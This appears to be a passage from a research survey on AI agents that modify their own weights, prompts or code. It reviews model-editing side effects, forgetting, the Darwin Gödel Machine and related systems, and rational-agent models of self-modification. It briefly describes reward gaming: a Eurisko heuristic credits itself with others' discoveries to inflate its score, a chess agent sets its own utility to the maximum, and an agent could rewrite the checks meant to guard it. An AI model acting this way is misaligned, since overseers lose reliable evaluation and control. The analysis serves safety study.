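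The converse also depends on the ban on outside copies. A practical agent could keep its weights in a file and use ordinary software to copy, edit and run them. Zhang and colleagues would say, correctly, that such an agent still depends on external support, but every program depends on a computer, and a file is not a human supervisor. The agent also doesn't need to edit every part of itself to improve. SIA became better at assigning criminal charges by retraining a model that had no description of its own weights.

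Their argument that current models fall short has a similar weakness. They point out that a model has far too many weights to read at once, and argue that any description of the weights could only be approximate, so errors would build up over repeated changes. But a computer stores weights as a finite string of digits and can copy them exactly. Running a copy of the successor shows what it does on a given task more accurately than any description would. It doesn't show why the successor does it, or what it would do on an untried task, and better self-knowledge would help with both.

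Even if these objections hold, an agent that can rewrite every part of itself can also rewrite any check it contains, including the evaluator meant to protect the rest. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a check that must survive every upgrade has to run where the agent has no write permission.

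## What else breaks when a neural network's weights are edited or retrained?

Even a check that an agent can't alter has to test specific abilities, and it is hard to list in advance every ability that a change to the weights might damage. Many facts and skills share the same weights, so a change that corrects one answer can also alter answers to seemingly unrelated questions.

### Why a change spills over

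Research on editing single facts gives the clearest account of this. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). In one example, they edited a model so that it placed Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. To find where a model stores such facts, they scrambled the subject's name so that the model answered wrongly, then restored parts of its original internal activity to see which brought back the right answer. Layers in the middle of the network mattered most.

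ROME treats one of these layers as a memory that turns keys into values. A key *k* is a list of numbers that stands for a subject, and a value *v* is a list of numbers that stands for what the model has stored about it. The layer's weights form a grid of numbers, the matrix *W*, and the layer looks up a value by multiplication: *v* = *Wk*. To give the key *k*<sub>e</sub> a new value *v*<sub>e</sub>, ROME replaces *W* with

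*W* + (*v*<sub>e</sub> − *Wk*<sub>e</sub>)(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>e</sub>)<sup>T</sup> / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>e</sub>)<sup>T</sup>*k*<sub>e</sub>).

The matrix *C* summarises the keys that the layer usually receives, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The edit disturbs the values of these usual keys less, in squared error, than any other change that gives *k*<sub>e</sub> its new value.

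The smallest possible disturbance may still be large. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out how far an edit moves the value of any other key *k*<sub>j</sub>. It moves by the intended change, *v*<sub>e</sub> − *Wk*<sub>e</sub>, multiplied by

*p* = (*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>e</sub>)<sup>T</sup>*k*<sub>j</sub> / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>e</sub>)<sup>T</sup>*k*<sub>e</sub>).

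The number *p* measures how much the two keys overlap. If it is 0, the edit leaves the other value alone.

Suppose the hospital agent has a layer with two weights, 50 and 25, that stores the minimum stock for three drugs. Each drug's key is a pair of numbers. To get a drug's minimum, the layer multiplies the first number by 50 and the second by 25, then adds the results. Someone edits the minimum for aspirin from 50 boxes to 60. With these three keys, ROME's formula adds 10 to the first weight and doesn't change the second.

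| Drug | Key | Minimum before | Minimum after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | (1, 0) | 50 | 60 |
| Insulin | (0.6, 0.8) | 50 | 56 |
| Morphine | (0.6, −0.8) | 10 | 16 |

Aspirin's key has an overlap of 0.6 with each of the others, so the values for insulin and morphine each change by 60 per cent as much as aspirin's. If the layer had stored only aspirin and insulin, the formula would have added 10 to the first weight and subtracted 7.5 from the second, and insulin would have stayed at 50. Two weights are too few to change one of three unrelated values without affecting the others.

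A real layer has far more weights, but also far more to store. Hu and colleagues found overlapping keys in every layer of the models they examined, which ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most overlaps were close to zero and a few were large, and bigger models had less overlap. The leaks add up over a series of edits, and the first edit is affected by leaks from all the later ones.

### From one edit to thousands

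Researchers usually check that an edited model gives the new answer, that it still does so when they rephrase the question, and that its answers to unrelated questions stay the same, which they call locality. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that an edit could ruin a model that still passed the locality test. After they used a single edit with the ROME method to teach GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, it could no longer write coherent text. They used another single edit to teach GPT-2 XL that Microsoft made a certain Apple product. The edited model passed the locality test but scored 55 per cent on a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, where guessing gives 50.

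These collapses were exceptions. In the GPT-J experiments, they occurred only when editing certain facts from one of two datasets. Yang and colleagues suggested watching for collapse by tracking a model's perplexity, which rises when the model gives lower probabilities to ordinary human text.

Gu, Xu and colleagues tested edited models on eight tasks, including arithmetic and summarising, in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024). Scores tended to fall as edits accumulated. With one method, a single edit that changed fewer than 1 per cent of the weights reduced a 7-billion-weight model's scores to almost zero on all eight tasks, though smaller losses were more common. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues found that most methods were safe for only a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits, the tested models answered every question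 with an empty string or random characters.

Later methods can make many more edits, partly because researchers better understand what they need to protect. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why mathematics and programming skills fail long before general knowledge does. Editing methods descended from ROME still use the matrix *C* to decide which directions to leave alone, and researchers usually estimate it from Wikipedia, which contains little code or step-by-step arithmetic. The edits can therefore disturb the directions those skills use.

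Kwon and colleagues instead estimated *C* from text that the model itself wrote after a single random word or word fragment. After 20,000 edits, a model with 8 billion weights solved 79.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 10.9 per cent when they estimated *C* from Wikipedia text. But with the same method, another model's combined score for preserved abilities still fell from 0.91 after 1,000 edits to 0.16 after 5,000.

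### Damage to the judgement of evidence

For an agent that edits itself repeatedly, the most serious risk is damage to the ability it uses to judge the results. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) looked for this kind of damage. Anand edited 1,000 facts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, and then tested it on unedited facts.

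Each test gave the model a question it had originally answered correctly, along with a passage. Some passages agreed with the original answer. Others gave a different answer, presented as a genuine update, as a plain false claim or as a false claim with unsupported appeals to authority. Anand measured which answer the model favoured, and how strongly, by

*M* = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer).

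*M* is positive when the model favours the alternative. If the model discriminates well, *M* should vary widely across passages, because the model should accept some and reject others.

The clearest result came from a gentle version of LoRA, a training method that learns a compact correction to the weights. Anand chose its settings only for successful edits and good locality. After 1,000 edits, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was unchanged at 0.6275. But when the passage made a plain false claim, the spread of the model's preferences across facts had shrunk by 36 per cent.

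A narrower spread does no harm if the model's most confident decisions are still the most likely to be right, because a system can act on those and refer the rest to a person. Anand therefore ranked the decisions by how strongly the model favoured one answer, then averaged the error rate over every possible cut-off, from acting on only the most confident decisions to acting on all of them. After editing, this average rose by 10.7 percentage points, and errors among the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent.

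Gentle LoRA made the model more likely to stick to its remembered answer, while MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads edits over several layers, made it more likely to accept the passage. Both raised the average error by about the same amount, so a general shift in how much the model trusts documents can't explain the harm.

Anand also ran several controls:

- Repeating the tests without any edits reproduced the original results, so the tests themselves didn't create the effect.
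- Adding random noise of the same size to the same layers raised the average error by only 0.5 points, about a twentieth of the effect of gentle LoRA.
- Adding enough noise to cut the MMLU score to 0.3725 raised it by 8.8 points. MEMIT raised it by 10.2 while the MMLU score stayed at 0.6050.
- Training each edit towards another fact's answer reproduced the narrowing of preferences that a more aggressive version of LoRA had caused after 100 edits. Anand therefore treated that version's result as a side effect of the training and left it out of his main claim.

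The gentle LoRA edits did some general damage, raising perplexity from 9.80 to 28.96. The harm could therefore have come from the model getting worse at language overall, especially since noise that raised perplexity almost as much did nearly as much harm. MEMIT is the better evidence against this explanation, because it did about as much harm as gentle LoRA but raised perplexity only to 11.49.

The damage also affected a more realistic task. Anand built a collection with a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question, plus 600 irrelevant ones. He ran the search once and gave every version of the model the same three documents per question. These were always the three competing documents, which made the test hard by design. The unedited model answered 59.2 per cent of the questions correctly. After 1,000 edits, accuracy was 47.1 per cent with gentle LoRA and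 45.4 per cent with MEMIT.

MEMIT had changed five layers, and Anand tried each change separately. None had much effect by itself, and removing any one undid only about half of the damage. An agent that tested the changes one at a time would have approved all five. This is a problem for the strategy of rebuilding Neurath's ship one plank at a time, because changes that each seem harmless may do damage together.

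Some editing methods did far worse. Three of Anand's five model-method pairings fell to about 0.25 on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. Edit success stayed at 1.00 in all three, and locality looked normal, so a gate that used only these standard editing tests would have accepted all three edited models.

One of the failures was AlphaEdit, which tries to confine edits to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. The edited model scored at chance after two orderings of the same 1,000 edits but 0.5175 after a third. When Anand applied the edits in batches of 200 instead of 100, it scored 0.5750. An agent could therefore find that an editing procedure works in a test and then ruin itself by making the same edits in a different order.

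These results come from one author and two models of about 7 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading systems. The main comparison uses only 174 facts. On the second model, Mistral-7B, the harm from gentle LoRA ranged from 4.7 to 14.9 percentage points depending on the order of the edits, so the size of the effect elsewhere is hard to predict. Anand's measure was also better at identifying which models would do badly with documents than which answers would be wrong. Even so, the effect appeared in both models, with two sets of facts and with rephrased questions, while matched noise had almost no effect each time.

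### Keeping new facts out of the shared weights

If the damage comes from shared weights, an agent could store new facts outside those weights. Some recent models have a separate memory that associates short sequences of words with learned lists of numbers. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes only this memory. To update the model's record of a person's employer, for example, it has the model phrase the fact in several ways, then adjusts the memory entries that those phrasings use. It makes smaller changes to entries that many other sentences also use.

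After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5 per cent of the original questions and 97.0 per cent of rephrased ones. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 86.8 to 85.2 per cent. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its original average score on six general tasks.

Performance fell most on a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Cai and colleagues suggest that the two sentences may call up different memory entries, only some of which have changed. It is unclear whether the model still weighs conflicting documents as well as before. The method suits new facts better than new skills because it doesn't change the part of the network that does most of the reasoning. To reason better, an agent would still have to change the shared weights.

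In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) compared twelve ways of adding knowledge to five models with 4 or 8 billion weights. They used results from cancer trials, such as the finding that one treatment was inferior to another for a certain patient group. The models received 283 updates in weekly batches. Thede and colleagues then asked the models about each result directly, with the question reworded, and with the two treatments reversed, and tested whether the models could use the result in their reasoning and recommendations.

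Continued training worked best overall, raising accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points on the direct questions and 19 on the reversed ones. However, performance on earlier updates fell by 20 to 30 points as new ones arrived, and general abilities declined by about 4 to 6 per cent. MEMIT and AlphaEdit learned much less and caused wider damage. MEMOIR, which adds a separate memory, did best on the direct questions, gaining 60 points, but later lost 32 points on earlier updates.

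Searching a store of documents instead of changing the weights caused almost no damage, but it improved results on direct questions by at most 11 points, partly because a standard keyword search found the right document only about 40 per cent of the time. When Thede and colleagues gave the models the correct evidence, accuracy rose by 20 to 50 points on every type of question, including those that needed reasoning, which no method that stored the knowledge in the model achieved.

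So for facts, an agent may do better to improve its search than to edit its weights. But search relies on the agent's ability to judge documents, which Anand's edits damaged. An agent that had already edited itself many times would therefore gain less from better search.

### When a model chooses its own training

Retraining usually changes many more weights than editing does, and its training objective doesn't protect abilities that the new examples don't use. Researchers call the loss of those abilities catastrophic forgetting. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1989 and describes a simple remedy called replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. If the old examples aren't available, the original model can generate substitutes before retraining begins.

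Retraining can raise a model's general score while making it much worse at a specific task. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained only on counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Its score on a general mathematics test rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its ability to recognise true theorems fell to zero. The paper argues that this wasn't ordinary forgetting, because the model had learned to always offer a counterexample, and training with a different reward later made it better at recognising true theorems than it was originally. A gate that checked only the general score would have approved the first round of training.

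In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training material. Their system, SEAL, gives the model a passage, and the model writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. The model then trains on the self-edit and answers questions without seeing the passage. SEAL rewards self-edits that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

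Training on the passages alone gave 33.5 per cent accuracy, hardly better than no training. Adding the model's first attempts at self-edits raised this to 39.7 per cent. After the model had learned from the rewards, its self-edits raised accuracy to 47.0 per cent, slightly more than material written by the much larger GPT-4.1 did.

Zweiger and colleagues then applied a series of self-edits and retested the model on every earlier passage after each one. Performance on the earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. The reward depended only on questions about the current passage, so a self-edit that erased an earlier one wasn't penalised. Zweiger and colleagues suggest changing the reward to penalise such losses, but this would protect only the abilities that someone thought to test.

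People still controlled most of the process. They supplied the passages and questions and set the training method. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including its scaffold, whereas SEAL's self-edits contain only training data and settings. An agent with that wider choice would have more ways to improve or damage itself.

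### Which training methods forget least

An agent may be able to reduce forgetting by choosing a better training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up objects, trying dozens of settings for each method. When the two methods reached the same level on a new task, reinforcement learning usually did much less damage to old abilities.

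Their explanation is that a task often has many correct answers, and reinforcement learning tends to favour those the model was already likely to give. They measured how far training had moved the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) log(π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) / π(*y*)),

where π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) and π(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after training. Suppose a model answers "4" to a sum 90 per cent of the time and "four" 10 per cent of the time, and both are correct. A reward for correctness gives it no reason to change, so the divergence stays at 0. If it imitates a teacher who writes "four" 90 per cent of the time, the divergence rises to about 1.8, although the model is no better at arithmetic.

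The divergence on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images, and 71 per cent in the language models. For the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed examples that were as close as possible to what the model would already have answered. Training the model to imitate these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the choice between imitation and reward.

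Learning to write numbers as words, such as "four", could make a model worse at arithmetic. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, show how this can happen in a simple mathematical model. The model scores each possible wording by adding a score for its meaning to a score for its style, then gives the wording with the highest total. If training strengthens a preference for one style enough, the style score can outweigh the meaning score, and the model gives a wrong answer in the preferred style. Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, imitating a teacher who is always correct causes errors on a task the model had mastered, while reinforcement learning causes none.

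Other experiments favour reinforcement learning. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot models forgot little when they learned a series of tasks this way, and that switching to supervised fine-tuning brought the forgetting back. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of a language model's internal circuits, though the model learned the new task more slowly.

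More recent work casts doubt on a simple ranking. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that some of the favourable studies used a narrow range of tasks. On a more varied series of image-and-text problems, both methods caused catastrophic forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning forgets far less than earlier studies reported if researchers choose its settings to preserve old abilities as well as teach new ones. Tuned this way, it was highly competitive with a method in which the model learns from its own outputs.

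These findings are compatible if forgetting depends mainly on how far training moves the model, since a careful choice of examples or settings can keep that distance small under either method. Some of the loss may also be reversible. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) cites evidence that some forgotten abilities return after a little retraining, or even with a carefully chosen prompt.

An agent could use the KL divergence as an early warning, because measuring it takes only examples of the new task, not a list of old abilities. But a small divergence wouldn't prove that an upgrade was harmless. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the link using average scores on standard benchmarks, including MMLU. Anand's model scored exactly the same on MMLU after 1,000 edits as before, even though the edits had damaged its judgement of evidence.

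## What happens when software agents rewrite their own code?

Editing one function in an agent's scaffold can break others that depend on it, and programs that rewrite their own code were damaging themselves long before language models existed. The scaffold still looks safer to change than the weights, because people can read it and editing one function leaves the text of the others unchanged.

### Eurisko

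Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived Eurisko in 1976 to overcome a weakness in his earlier program, AM, which couldn't change the several hundred rules of thumb, or heuristics, it used to explore mathematics. As Johnson (1984) recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, AM started from set theory and rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets worked poorly on numbers, so he designed Eurisko to revise its heuristics as well as its concepts.

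In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reports that randomly changing heuristics written as blocks of code almost always produced useless rules, and often harmful ones. He then devised a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Small changes in this language usually produced a rule that at least made sense.

Lenat stored Eurisko's control loop, which chose what to work on and which heuristics to apply, in the same editable form. He wanted the program to improve the loop too, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs". He blamed its poor understanding of programming and of how learning works.

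Eurisko could catch some of its own faults. It recorded how long its functions usually took, which helped it notice when it might be in an infinite loop. Lenat had to catch others. Johnson describes one heuristic that did little except trigger itself repeatedly. Another only found the most valuable concepts and entered its own name as their creator, yet its usefulness score rose rapidly, so an automatic check that relied on those scores would have kept it.

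Lenat left Eurisko running overnight, then read the results each morning and removed mistakes. In 1981 Eurisko designed a fleet that won a national war-game tournament. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40, partly because he had removed errors that would have wasted an enormous amount of its time. Eurisko's successes are therefore evidence about self-modification under human review, not about a program improving itself alone.

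### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models are much better programmers than Eurisko was. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, uses this skill to improve a coding agent by having it rewrite its own scaffold. The first agent has only two tools, one that runs commands and one that views or replaces whole files. Each round then has five steps:

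1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The choice is random but favours agents with high scores and few children.
2. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the log of one task that the parent failed, and proposes an improvement. Its instructions ask for something general, not a fix for that task.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
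4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents on SWE-bench go on to a total of 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

Rong He (2026), who reanalysed the system's logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the weight for choosing a parent as

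σ(10(*s* − 0.5)) / (1 + *c*),

where *s* is the agent's score, *c* is its number of children, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth has a weight of about 0.05. Once the better agent has four children, its weight falls to 0.1. Weak agents always keep some chance of selection, so a change that lowers the score at first can still lead to something better. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored below their own parents.

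The fifth step guards against losing the ability to edit code, which is the most serious loss for these agents because they need that ability to repair themselves. The agents also can't alter the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Their model is frozen, so a bad rewrite can damage an agent's tools or working procedure but not the model's weights.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. Another run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

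Selecting agents on a small test exaggerated their progress. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, compared with 30.7 on the whole benchmark. But much of the improvement was real, because it carried over to a different model and a different benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5. The SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although it had never trained on that benchmark.

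### What a single rewrite achieves

A rising best score shows that the whole process works, but not that the agents learn much from their failures. To test whether they do, He used the fact that the system normally picks the failed task at random. If the log of a failure helps an agent fix it, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

In the 145 modifications that allowed this comparison, 12 children solved the task that had prompted the change. The expected number was 16.4 if the choice of task made no difference. The children solved 8.3 per cent of the prompting tasks and 11.6 per cent of the parents' other failures, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points but could have missed one of a few points.

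The changes may still have been useful. A change that helped equally with every failed task would give no special advantage to the task that prompted it. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. That is a sensible improvement for almost any coding task.

However, most rewrites had little net effect. Out of 58 tasks on SWE-bench, a typical rewrite made the agent pass about 7 that it had failed before and fail about 6 that it had passed. Some of these changes were probably luck, since the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Rewrites raised the score by an average of 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points.

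In the main SWE-bench run, only 49 per cent of self-modification attempts produced a working agent. The share rose from 43 per cent in the first half of the run to 55 per cent in the second, so repeated self-modification didn't reduce the agents' ability to make working successors. In a comparison run, the initial agent edited all its descendants instead of letting them edit themselves, and the share of working agents fell from 42 to 23 per cent as the run went on. On Polyglot, 75 per cent of attempts succeeded when agents edited themselves, compared with 23 per cent when the initial agent did all the editing.

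Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage over the fixed editor to self-improvement that builds on itself. The logs only partly support this. Later agents were better at producing children that ran, but He found no sign that higher-scoring parents made more useful changes, and the average gain from a rewrite fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. The benefit of more reliable editing is also limited, because a success rate that starts at 43 per cent can at most slightly more than double.

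### How random changes can add up

Selection may explain how the best score could more than double when the average rewrite achieves so little. Suppose an agent solves 20 per cent of its tasks, and each rewrite is equally likely to raise or lower its true score by 6 points. If every new version replaces the old one, the expected score stays at 20 per cent, however many rewrites the agent makes. If the agent instead uses a perfect test to keep the better of the old and new versions each time, half the rewrites add 6 points and the other half are discarded. The expected score then rises by 3 points per round, reaching 50 per cent after ten rounds.

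The Darwin Gödel Machine is slower than this because many rewrites fail and its tests are noisy. To see whether selection could still account for the results, He simulated the SWE-bench runs using the system's own rules for choosing parents and keeping children. The simulated rewrites had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones seemed to.

| SWE-bench run | Best score observed | Median best score in simulation |
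|---|---|---|
| Agents edit themselves, with an archive | 50% | 51% |
| Initial agent edits all descendants | 39% | 44% |
| Latest working agent edits itself, no archive | 23% | 24% |

In the run without an archive, each working child replaced its parent even if it was worse. The run's score started at 20.0 per cent and never rose above 23.3 per cent in 80 rounds. By He's estimate, the run would probably have scored higher if its rewrites had raised the score by more than about half a point on average.

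The simulations show that selection among changes with no average benefit would have been enough to produce the scores, but they don't show that this happened. Their settings came from the same runs they were meant to explain, and rewrites with a small average benefit could have produced similar scores. The logs also come from one system that used o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both far weaker than current models. "Random" here describes only whether a change helps. Truly random edits to a program would nearly always crash it, so the models contributed a great deal by proposing changes plausible enough to test.

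If this account is right, most of the protection against competence risk came from the tests, not from the agents' judgement of their own upgrades. An agent that was just as skilled at editing but had a poor test could have kept the harmful rewrites.

### When an agent sees its own mistake

He also ran experiments in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own written instructions. Unlike the agent that rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, this model saw the question it had failed and the correct answer, which made a difference. When the instructions contained no deliberate mistakes, 14 of 27 revisions fixed the question that had prompted them, compared with 7.6 expected by chance.

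But those revisions lowered the model's overall score by an average of 19.0 percentage points, and only four raised it. On average, they corrected 28 per cent of the model's wrong answers and spoiled 31 per cent of its right ones. The score fell so far because the model had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

In more than half of the newly broken answers, the model ran out of space, used the wrong format or never gave a final answer. A line in the original instructions had told it to keep its reasoning short and how to format its answer, and many revisions had rewritten that line. In a second study, where the model couldn't change this part, similar revisions lowered scores by at most about one point on average on questions held back for testing. The studies differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that it is best not to let an agent change some parts of its scaffold.

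Revisions helped more when the instructions had a definite fault. When he planted several bad rules, including one to round results to the nearest ten, revisions raised the score by an average of 5.4 points. Five of the six revisions prompted by a rounding failure fixed that problem.

Another planted rule required the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" when the expected answer was "5". None of the 12 revisions prompted by such failures fixed the problem. In six of them, the model concluded that it had failed to follow the rule, when following the rule had caused the failure. Two revisions stated the rule more firmly, even though the agent could see the right answer. A much stronger model might not make this mistake.

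### Better parents and better evidence

Later systems try to improve on the Darwin Gödel Machine by choosing parents differently or by giving the agent more evidence about its failures. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that the best-scoring agents will have the best descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score that guides the Darwin Gödel Machine had a correlation of only 0.285 with the success of an agent's later descendants, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

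The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent together with all its descendants, dividing the number of tasks they have passed by the number they have attempted. Suppose one agent passes 5 of 10 tasks, but its two children pass only 2 of 10 each. The three agents' combined score is 9 out of 30, or 30 per cent. Another agent passes only 3 of 10, but its two children pass 6 of 10 each, which gives a combined score of 50 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose the second agent for the next rewrite, while the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour the first.

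This measure had a correlation of 0.778 with later success. Its advantage over the old measure shrank when Wang and colleagues weighted all agents equally instead of giving more weight to those with more test results. The correlations were then 0.512 for the new measure and 0.406 for the old one. In a direct comparison starting from 40 per cent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 per cent. The difference was only two tasks out of 60, but the newer system used less than half the computing time.

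A third system in the comparison, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, got stuck after 360 of its 800 planned evaluations. Its attempts to modify itself repeatedly sent the model more text than it could process at once. The resulting errors prevented any further self-modification, including changes that might have fixed the problem.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley method of choosing parents but changes what the agent sees before a rewrite. Sometimes the agent compares its attempts at two different tasks, and sometimes it compares its attempt at a task with an attempt by an agent from another branch of the family tree. A single failure might have many causes, but if an agent fails two tasks that have little in common except that both require edits to several files, the editing tool becomes a more likely cause.

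On 60 Polyglot tasks, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised an agent's score from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 with the same number of tests and rewrites. This suggests that better evidence can make rewrites more useful than they were in He's study of the older system. But it is unclear how much each kind of comparison contributed. When Liu and colleagues removed one kind, the score was 79.7, and when they removed the other it was 74.6, so neither kind alone did much better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The two may work especially well together, or the full system may have had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

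They also tested the Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs to large codebases. The original agent scored 16.7 per cent. The Mendel agent scored 10 points higher, but the Huxley agent fell to 13.3 per cent, although its Polyglot score had risen by 27 points. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but there was no sign that the large gain on Polyglot had helped on SWE-bench Pro. Liu and colleagues warn that even good evidence may lead to a bad rewrite, and that an agent's descendants can inherit the error.

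### A clinical agent that became unstable

These coding agents could measure their progress on dozens of tasks. Self-improvement is less dependable when the test contains only a few informative cases, as Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) at Massachusetts General Hospital found in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. They used a system called Pythia to find three symptoms in patients' notes. Pythia rewrites its prompt, not its program code. It classifies a set of notes, explains its errors and uses the explanations to try to write a better prompt.

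Pythia began with only the name of a symptom and ran for seven rounds. It had 200 notes for development, and Cagan and colleagues kept another 200 for validation. They measured performance by the F1 score,

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of cases found, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of cases missed. The score is 1 if the system finds every case without false alarms, and 0 if it finds none. On the validation notes, it fell between the first and last rounds for all three symptoms.

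| Symptom | Share of notes with it | F1, first round | F1, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Brain fog from Long COVID | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The system's performance varied most on brain fog. It found every case in some rounds and none in two others. Each attempt to reduce false alarms made it miss real cases, and each attempt to recover those cases overcorrected. The accuracy score did not reveal the problem because only six of the 200 validation notes recorded brain fog. A system that missed all six and raised four false alarms would still be 95 per cent accurate.

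Cagan and colleagues say that rarer symptoms made the system less stable. That fits the swings but not the overall losses, since shortness of breath was the most common symptom and its score fell more than the score for chest pain.

Pythia already went back to the previous prompt whenever a new one scored worse, and it used the failed prompt as an example of what to avoid. This safeguard didn't prevent the decline. Cagan and colleagues then added a second agent, which told the system to try a different approach whenever a round brought no improvement. For brain fog, the best F1 score on the development notes rose to 0.47, but the score on the validation notes was 0 because the system had fitted its prompt to the few cases in the development notes.

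Choosing the prompt with the best development score after all seven rounds worked better. This avoided the worst failures, but it selected the first round's prompt for every symptom, so the six later rounds contributed nothing to the final system. For brain fog, the second round's prompt would have scored 0.44 on the validation notes instead of 0.25, but the first round's prompt had the better development score.

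## Can the mere option to self-modify harm a rational agent?

Pythia, the clinical system, would have done better on all three symptoms if it had lost the ability to rewrite its prompt after the first round. An ideally rational agent shouldn't have this problem, because it can decline any change that would make things worse. But this requires it to correctly value its own future after the change.

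### Three ways to value a successor

Everitt and colleagues studied this in a model where, at every step, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) it will follow at the next step. They compared three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
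| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its successor's | Makes only harmless changes |

The chess agent that gave itself the maximum score is hedonistic. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a utility function that always returns 1 has a value of 100 to the agent. No future could have a higher value, so the agent has every reason to make the change.

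The ignorant agent keeps its goal but may lose its competence. Let π be its present policy and π′ the policy of a possible successor. When a realistic agent considers taking action *a* and becoming that successor, it calculates

*Q*(*a*, π′) = E[*u* + γ*V*<sup>π′</sup>],

where *u* is what it earns now and *V*<sup>π′</sup> is the value of a future in which the successor acts. An ignorant agent calculates

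*Q*(*a*, π′) = E[*u* + γ*V*<sup>π</sup>].

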